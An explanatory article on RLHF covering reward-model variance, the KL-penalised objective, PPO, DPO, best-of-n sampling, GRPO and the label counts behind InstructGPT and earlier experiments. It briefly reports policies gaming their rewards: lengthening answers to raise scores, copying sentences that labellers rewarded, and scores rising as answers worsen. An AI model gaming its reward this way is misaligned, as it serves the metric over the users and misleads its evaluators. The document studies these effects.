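*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of training, no doubt partly because all the accuracies fell between 73 and 76 per cent. A stricter score that also considered whether the rationale was sound had a correlation of 0.95. Apparently, some correct verdicts rested on bad reasons, which might not hold for other answers.

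### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor trainer

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often. If they score 1 and 0, A is 0.5 above the average, so the update favours it. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is just as correct, but A is only 0.01 above the average and the update towards it is a fiftieth as strong.

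Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a reward model that gives widely different scores to answers the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to those it does. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. Other things being equal, cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement by ten.

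They also tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from a public dataset. A sixth ranked every pair perfectly but had artificially compressed scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

| Share of comparisons from the policy's own answers | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
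|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality, as scored by another, stronger reward model, had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to including the artificial perfect ranker. The advantage of high variance was greatest early in training. With longer training, inaccurate reward models stopped improving the policy sooner, and some could start to make it worse.

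The table also shows why a benchmark can mislead. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate of the five on that kind of answer and the least accurate on the policy's answers, which are the only ones it has to score while the policy is being trained.

Xie and colleagues may have encountered the same variance problem. Their 8-billion-parameter scorer was more accurate than their 1.7-billion-parameter one, but the policy trained with it reached only 0.506 on their science test, compared with 0.643 for the policy trained with the smaller scorer. The larger scorer gave many of the policy's answers nearly the same extreme score, so the training method, which compares several answers to each prompt, had smaller score differences to learn from.

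Variance can't explain every such case. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories using judges that only named the better of two, so there were no scores to bunch together. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet in seven of eight settings they produced weaker policies than judges that answered at once. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2 per cent accurate than after further training, when it was 82.3 per cent accurate. The judges may have become less reliable on the policy's stories, which were unlike the ones they had learned from, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers also used another trained model to measure quality. When they tried a different measure on 80 pairs of stories, the policies from the quick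 judges won only 42.

Larger reward models often do better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the largest reward model NVIDIA tried, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best chat results, while policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter one tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. But size didn't help in Xie and colleagues' experiment. A reward model that suits one policy also may not suit another. In Malik and colleagues' tests, results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model had learned from a different kind of prompt. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

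## Training the language model against the learned reward

With a reward model in place, trainers can start changing the language model itself. For each prompt, they try to maximise

average score of the policy's answers − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β (beta) is a positive number that sets the strength of the KL penalty. The larger β is, the more the policy has to gain in score to justify moving away.

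### The policy that maximises the objective

The KL penalty changes which policy is best. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly.

Let π₀(A) be the starting model's probability of answer A, and π(A) the policy's. Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. Per unit of probability moved, the average score changes by r(A) − r(B), and the KL divergence changes by log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)). If the change in score were larger than β times the change in divergence, the move would improve the policy. If it were smaller, the opposite move would. At the best policy the two must therefore be equal:

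r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

This has to hold for every pair of answers, so log(π/π₀) must equal r/β plus a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Taking exponentials gives

π(A) = π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

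The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also knew it before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. The formula doesn't depend on where the scores come from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective and solution for human preferences and for answers that a program can check.

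### Reweighting in numbers

Suppose every answer to a prompt is either good or poor, and the reward model scores the good ones 3 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would choose a good answer over a poor one 95 per cent of the time, or at odds of 20 to 1. With β at 1, the best policy's odds of giving a good answer are also 20 times the starting model's. If the starting model gave good answers 5 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 19), the new odds are about 20 to 19, or 51 per cent. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 20 squared, or about 400.

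| Good answers from the starting model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 51% | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.04% |

The same reward model can greatly improve one policy and barely improve another, depending on how often the starting model gave good answers. If the starting model gave an answer zero probability, the formula leaves that probability at zero, however high the answer's score. So this kind of training reweights what the model can already produce. This partly explains why it needs so few labels. The model supplies the answers, so the comparisons only have to show which are better.

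"Good answers" here must mean a whole class of answers, because any particular wording of a long answer is extremely improbable, even from a model that answers well every time.

The penalty is also often weaker than the table suggests. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. With that value, a one-point gap would multiply the odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, and the best policy would give even the one-in-a-million answer almost every time. Real training stops far short of that policy because it can only reinforce answers the model produces. InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 answers during training, so a one-in-a-million kind of answer would probably never have appeared unless training on other answers had made it more common.

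### A policy-gradient update

Trainers can't simply apply the formula, because calculating Z means adding up a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible answers of 100 tokens. They instead sample some answers and adjust the policy a little at a time, using a family of methods called policy gradients. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes the loop. A small example goes like this:

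1. The policy writes four answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them 4, 2, 1 and 1. For each answer, the software also calculates log(π/π₀) and subtracts β times that number from the score. At the very first update this changes nothing, because the policy is still identical to the starting model. Later on, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 2.3β points, which is about 0.05 with InstructGPT's β.
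3. The software subtracts a baseline, such as the average score. Ignoring the small penalty, the average is 2, which leaves 2, 0, −1 and −1. These differences are called advantages.
4. The update changes the network's parameters to raise the log-probability of the first answer and lower those of the last two, in proportion to their advantages. The second answer was only average, so it gets no push.

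The baseline matters because the zero point of the reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the model had scored the same answers 14, 12, 11 and 11, an update without a baseline would strongly push up the probability of all four. Over many samples, the average update would be the same as with a baseline, since probabilities add up to 1 and answers pushed up less would lose probability to the others. With only four samples, though, the policy would mostly learn to repeat whatever it happened to write. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update.

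Rare answers are slow to learn even when they appear. In the example with good and poor answers, suppose training can adjust only the log-odds of a good answer. If good answers have probability p, the average push on the log-odds is p(1 − p) times the score gap. With a gap of 3, that is 0.14 when p is 5 per cent and 0.000003 when p is one in a million. The second case is an extreme example of the low score variance that Razin and colleagues studied.

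### What PPO adds

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so trainers want to use each batch for several updates. But each update changes the policy, so the answers soon no longer come from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated updates on the same samples often ruined the policy by changing it too much. Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive for large changes.

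For each token in a sampled answer, PPO divides the token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling. Ouyang and colleagues set the limits on this ratio at 0.2 either side of 1. For a token sampled at a probability of 10 per cent, the updates stop raising the probability above 12 per cent if the token's advantage is positive, and stop lowering it below 8 per cent if the advantage is negative. The limit doesn't apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later updates can still correct it.

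Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with a limit of 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without a limit averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one task. The best version with a KL penalty instead of a limit averaged 0.74.

PPO usually also replaces the simple average with a learned baseline. At each token, a separate value network predicts the reward the answer will eventually get. Suppose the prediction is 2 after a good start, but a false claim lowers it to 0.5. The tokens in that claim then get most of the penalty, whereas a simple average would give every token in the answer the same advantage. This adds another large network, so PPO needs four in all: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value network.

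In InstructGPT's training, the policy generated answers in batches of 512, and the trainers split each batch into eight updates of 64 answers. The whole run took about 500 batches, or 4,000 updates. PPO's limit restrains how far the policy moves during each batch's eight updates, while the KL penalty restrains its total movement over the run.

### Mixing in pretraining text

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. Its scores fell on French-to-English translation, on SQuAD and DROP, which test answering questions about a passage, and on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" and worried that this tax would tempt people to use more capable but less aligned models.

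To remedy this, they kept pretraining the model during reinforcement learning. For each group of sampled answers, they also took passages from GPT-3's original training data and calculated the ordinary next-token update for them. They multiplied this update by 27.8 and added it to the PPO update. Over the run, they used about two million passages, eight times the number of sampled answers. Unless they say otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with this mixture.

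Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reduced the drops in performance on all the tests. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still did worse on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained without the mixture.

Increasing the penalty's weight, β, was a simpler remedy, but it didn't work. It lowered the reward a lot, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the fine-tuned model gave similar results. This is probably because the penalty is computed only on the policy's answers to the customers' prompts. A model can stay close to its starting point on those and still drift on French news articles. The pretraining text covers far more of what the model had learned.

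### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding part of RLHF. Training the largest InstructGPT this way, with pretraining text mixed in, took about twelve times as much computation as training it on demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip this step by rearranging the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

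The formula turns scores into a policy. Solving it for the score instead gives

r(A) = β × log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + β × log Z

so any policy can be treated as the best policy for some set of scores. Z is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two scores. In the difference, Z cancels:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

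The earlier example shows that this works. With β at 1, the share of good answers rose from 5 to 51.4 per cent, a factor of 10.3, and the share of poor ones fell from 95 to 48.6 per cent, a factor of 0.51. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 20.1, and the natural logarithm of that is 3, the score gap we started with.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression in place of the reward model's scores. The loss is still −log sigmoid of a difference, as in reward-model training, but it now trains the policy. Every comparison pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, more strongly when the policy's implied scores rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

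DPO needs only the comparisons, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. It uses no separate reward model or value network, and requires no sampling during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of film reviews, and at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

DPO still assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is right and requires choosing β. It also gives up the reward model's ability to score new answers, so it learns only from the answers in the dataset, even after the policy has stopped writing anything like them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, DPO should produce the same policy as training against a learned reward, but in practice the two-stage method often does better.

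The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. For example, it falls if the preferred answer drops to half its old probability and the rejected one drops to a tenth. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be ones that no labeller has seen.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being good, the chance that 16 answers include at least one good one is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56 per cent. So best-of-16 does slightly better than the trained policy with β at 1, provided the reward model gives good answers higher scores than bad ones.

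We can also treat best-of-n as a policy and measure its KL divergence from the starting model. Papers commonly gave this divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. For 16 answers, that is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

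The formula is approximately correct when each answer is so improbable that the model is unlikely to write the same one twice, as is normal for long answers. If the reward model also gives each answer a different score, best-of-16 picks the highest-scoring of the good answers, and that extra selection adds to the divergence. In the simplified example, where all good answers have equal scores, the true divergence is only about 1.0. There, best-of-16 is identical to the best policy for the KL-penalised objective with β at about 0.94.

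Each additional sample helps less. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n, as scored by the reward model, can beat a single answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94 per cent for 16 answers and 97 per cent for 32. Rare answers remain out of reach here too, because it takes about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-million answer.

Several experiments cited by Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n gains at least as much as reinforcement learning for a given divergence. But best-of-n requires the model to write n answers for every question, while reinforcement learning does its extra sampling only during training. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on its own best answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this rejection sampling and treats it as the most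 basic form of RLHF.

### Algorithms in use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods are still in use, often in the same model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe for open models as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO became popular in late 2023, after people worked out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates, and Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 both used it. OpenAI also sells DPO as a service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1-mini on preferences about only 219 questions per run.

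Many developers have moved from PPO to methods without a value network. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.6. If four are correct, each of those has an advantage of 1. Some researchers drop the division because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Others want to keep that weight because a single correct answer to a hard problem may be the most useful example in the batch.

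GRPO kept PPO's limit on each token, so a rare but important token stops contributing to the update once it passes the limit. Developers of very large models have therefore changed the limit. GSPO applies a single limit to the whole answer, and CISPO caps each token's weight in the update without dropping any token.

Training recipes have also become longer. DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 examples for fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. For several models from 2026, developers trained separate copies as specialists in different domains, then trained one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on answers that the final model wrote itself. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and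 DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten each.

The KL penalty has become less common, and many developers switch it off when they train models to reason. In that training, the reward can come from a program that checks a proof or runs a test, which is harder to exploit than a reward model, whose scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Without the penalty, the formula for the best policy no longer applies, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.

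## The reported gains and the data behind them

The claim that RLHF needs little data rests mainly on four experiments published between 2017 and 2022. Each paper counted its data differently, so the 700 labels in the first and the 33,000 in the last can't be compared without conversion.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks with a known reward, such as the score in a game, and hid that reward from the agent (the program that learns to act). The agent could learn the goal only from people's choices between pairs of short clips. The researchers then used the hidden reward to check how well it had done. They also let every run continue after a simulated robot fell over. Normally the run would end there, and an agent could learn from this alone that falling is bad.

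On eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. An author labelled the comparisons for two of the tasks, and contractors labelled the rest after reading a description of one or two sentences. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. The researchers also tried error-free labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as these to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the Ant task, where they were better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

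Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. The labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

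The researchers also tested the method on goals that nobody knows how to program as a reward, which are the kind it is meant for. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A different robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and the Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers did all this labelling themselves. On the robot tasks and games with a known reward, each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the results it is compared with are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

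One explanation for these results is that the goals were simple. In every robot task, the true reward was a quadratic function of a few features, such as positions and velocities, and a network can approximate such a function from few examples. Knowledge from pretraining can't explain the results, because the agents started from random networks.

The other explanation is that the reward model, rather than a person, scores most of the agents' behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' experience. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnick and colleagues, 2024) explains why this percentage can be so low. In its algorithm, the reward model learns from the comparisons first and then stays fixed while the policy improves over many steps. The ratio of comparisons to samples is therefore roughly 1 divided by the number of steps. In the paper's simulation,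 the ratio fell from 0.96 per cent with 50 steps to 0.25 per cent with 200, with the same number of comparisons. So a figure below 1 per cent partly reflects how much experience reinforcement learning uses.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Labelling was already so cheap that halving its cost again would have saved only about $18, less than the cost of the computing.

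### From style to summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model continued excerpts from books, and labellers picked the best of four continuations. In one version of the task they looked for positive and happy text, and in another for vivid description. After training on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88 per cent of the time for happy text and 86 per cent for vivid text. Models trained on 20,000 choices were hardly better, and were preferred to those trained on 5,000 only 52 and 53 per cent of the time.

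The untuned model was easy to beat, since nothing in its prompt asked for happy or vivid text. A stronger baseline was a model trained to score well with a sentiment classifier, which the researchers had built from Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to this baseline in 77 per cent of cases, so a few thousand judgements on the actual task were more useful than a classifier from a related one.

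Summaries were harder, and the model mostly learned to copy. The researchers collected 60,000 labels for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones a suspiciously high 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. The model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred the trivial method of copying the first three sentences of the text to the trained model, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

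Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked a sample, the copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. But the labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and labellers could work fast by just checking whether a sentence appeared in the text. The 96 per cent win rate therefore showed that the training had worked as designed, but also that the labellers were not measuring what the researchers wanted.

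*Learning to summarize from human feedback* responded by putting much more effort into each label. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. In paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post.

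The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons this way and trained two feedback models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model about ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries, and about 70 per cent for the larger feedback model.

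This is the original version of the claim that a little feedback beats a much bigger model, and the choice of summaries to compare against explains part of the result. The imitating model learned from more than 100,000 summaries by Reddit users and was then tested against summaries of the same kind, so a perfect imitator of any size would win about half the time. A model trained on comparisons can do better than the people who wrote its examples, because labellers can recognise a better summary than the average user writes.

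Length explains some of the remaining gain, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70 to 65 per cent. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitating model of the same size. Other measures also point to a real improvement. Labellers gave the preference-trained model's summaries a perfect overall score 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the imitating model's and 23 per cent for the users' own.

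The labels were expensive, taking thousands of hours to collect. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't test the obvious alternative of spending the same money on excellent human-written summaries and training on those. The experiment therefore can't show that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time.

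### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Labellers wrote the answers to all 12,725 training prompts in the first stage, and they wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because labellers often wrote one instruction with a set of worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by choosing different examples. Most of the answers were short. Those for the labeller-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. All the demonstrations, including those kept for validation, contain only about 620,000 tokens.

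In the second stage, labellers ranked the answers to 33,207 training prompts. Before ranking them, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 and filled in a checklist, such as whether it contained made-up facts or violence. The researchers set aside rankings for another 17,887 prompts to validate the reward model, so people ranked answers to about 51,000 prompts in all.

Labellers evaluated the models by judging their answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been in the training set. The researchers mostly scored each model by how often labellers preferred its answers to those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone. On this measure, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. The table compares models that all had 175 billion parameters. FLAN and T0 here are versions of GPT-3 that the researchers fine-tuned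 on two public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with instructions added.

| Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations only | 73% (±2) |
| InstructGPT | FLAN | 78% (±4) |
| InstructGPT | T0 | 79% (±4) |
| FLAN | Demonstrations only | 30% (±2) |
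| T0 | Demonstrations only | 27% (±2) |

The test could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. The prompts were plain instructions that customers had written for early versions of InstructGPT, and the judges had also supplied the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced no training data. The results were similar each time.

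As well as improving in tone, InstructGPT models made things up less often than GPT-3 models on tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising a text. They did so 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3 models.

The results for FLAN and T0 are the most useful for judging how much data is enough. The researchers trained each on about 900,000 examples, some 70 times the number of demonstrations, yet labellers preferred the model trained on demonstrations at least 70 per cent of the time. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, because FLAN's score from the reward model stopped rising after about 400,000. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the examples. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, like classification and question answering, but these made up only about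 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The small dataset was effective partly because it closely matched the tasks later used to test the models.

This training took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. Training it on demonstrations took 4.9, or 0.13 per cent as much, and training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in this kind of training was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models.

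### How much the comparisons contributed

The figure of 85 per cent measures InstructGPT against GPT-3 with no few-shot prompt or further training, so it combines the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. Labellers ranked this plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then the model trained on demonstrations, and InstructGPT highest.

The Bradley-Terry model converts win rates into score gaps, which allow a rough comparison of the steps. InstructGPT's win rate of 85 per cent against GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points, and its 71 per cent against GPT-3 with a prompt corresponds to 0.90. By this measure, a good prompt closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training. To find the prompt, two of the researchers spent an hour each experimenting with GPT-3, and the team used the prefix that the reward model scored highest. More work on the prompt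 might have closed more of the gap.

The remaining 0.90 points are harder to divide between demonstrations and comparisons, because the published figures aren't fully consistent. InstructGPT was preferred to the model trained on demonstrations 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.01 points. That is larger than its lead over the prompted GPT-3, even though labellers ranked the prompted GPT-3 below the model trained on demonstrations. Taken literally, the figures would mean that the demonstrations added nothing beyond what the prompt already did.

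The other rows give an indirect estimate. If we ignore ties, the model trained on demonstrations beat FLAN 70 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.86, and InstructGPT beat FLAN 78 per cent of the time, a gap of 1.27. The difference of 0.41 implies that InstructGPT should beat the model trained on demonstrations only 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation with T0 gives 58 per cent. The mismatch could come from chance, from different samples of prompts, or from preferences that don't fit on a single scale.

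| Source of the estimate | InstructGPT's win rate over demonstrations only | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measured directly | 73% | 1.01 |
| Calculated through FLAN | 60% | 0.41 |
| Calculated through T0 | 58% | 0.32 |

Comparisons therefore account for between a third and all of the improvement that a good prompt could not produce. Even a third of that improvement is a clear gain, but it is much smaller than a reader would expect from the 85 per cent figure.

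The comparisons may also have helped more than the experiment shows. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose the few-shot prompt, to pick the best version of the model trained on demonstrations, and to decide when to stop training FLAN and T0. Every baseline except plain GPT-3 had therefore benefited a little from the comparisons.

InstructGPT used more human work than the model trained only on demonstrations. That model learned from answers to about 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also used rankings for 33,000 more. Adding comparisons helped, but as with the summaries, nobody tested whether using the same hours to write more demonstrations would have helped as much.

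### Preference and ability

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on standard tests. Those scores show that the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model does not mean feedback can replace a hundredfold increase in size. The table gives scores out of 100 for prompts that included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
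| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| Judging whether a statement follows from a text (RTE) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 |
| Classifying film reviews (SST) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
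| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| French-to-English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

Training on human feedback left the small InstructGPT's abilities roughly unchanged. On each of the eight tests, it scored within six points of the untuned model of the same size and 6 to 23 points below the large GPT-3. The large model also led on all eight when the prompt contained no worked examples.

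On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 28.5 per cent of the time in the usual question format, compared with 25.1 per cent for the large GPT-3. Both scores were low, and the difference was small.

Labellers could prefer the weaker model because of what customers asked for. If someone wants an advertisement or a list of ideas, a modest attempt is more useful than a fluent continuation of the prompt that doesn't do what they asked. Labellers might well have preferred the large model on difficult mathematics problems, at least with a suitable prompt.

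Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but for the final evaluation Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the wording of one set of instructions.

### Counting the labels

InstructGPT's 33,000 is the number of prompts. Each prompt's ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the training set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. Ouyang and colleagues say there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. That would mean about 330,000 pairs, and would fit a typical ranking of five answers.

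How InstructGPT's preference data compares in size with that of later systems depends on the unit. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over 1 million binary comparisons. That is about thirty times InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, but only about three times its number of pairs, since a ranking of five answers gives ten pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap in content, so counting them all exaggerates InstructGPT's data. A fairer measure is information in bits. A ranking of five answers has 120 possible orders and holds at most 6.9 bits, so InstructGPT's rankings hold at most about 230,000 bits in total. A million separate comparisons hold at most a million bits, a little over four times as much.

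The table puts the experiments on this scale. It ignores ties and assumes error-free labels, so the actual amount of information is considerably lower in every case. For three newer open models, the developers used human labels too indirectly to allow a conversion.

| Experiment or model | What the labels are | Number | Most they could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Choices between two clips | 700 per task | 700 bits |
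| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Choices between two clips | 5,500 per game | 5,500 bits |
| GPT-2, style | Best of four continuations | 5,000 per style | 10,000 bits |
| GPT-2, summaries | Best of four summaries | 60,000 per dataset | 120,000 bits |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Choices between two summaries | 64,832 | 65,000 bits |
| InstructGPT | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,207 | 150,000 to 610,000 bits |
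| Llama 2 | Choices between two answers | Over 1 million | Over 1 million bits |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Existing collections, including part of a set of 140,000 human votes | No total published | – |
| Olmo 3 | Pairs, nearly all labelled without people | About 260,000 | – |
| Rufus-Air | Scores from an existing public reward model | No new labels | – |

The smallest entry for a language model is the 5,000 choices used to train GPT-2 to write happy continuations. Those choices could hold no more than 10,000 bits, as much as 1,250 characters of plain text, and the goal was narrow enough to describe in two words. The number of choices grows as the goal becomes harder to describe, from a single style to good summaries of one kind of post, and then to good answers to almost anything.

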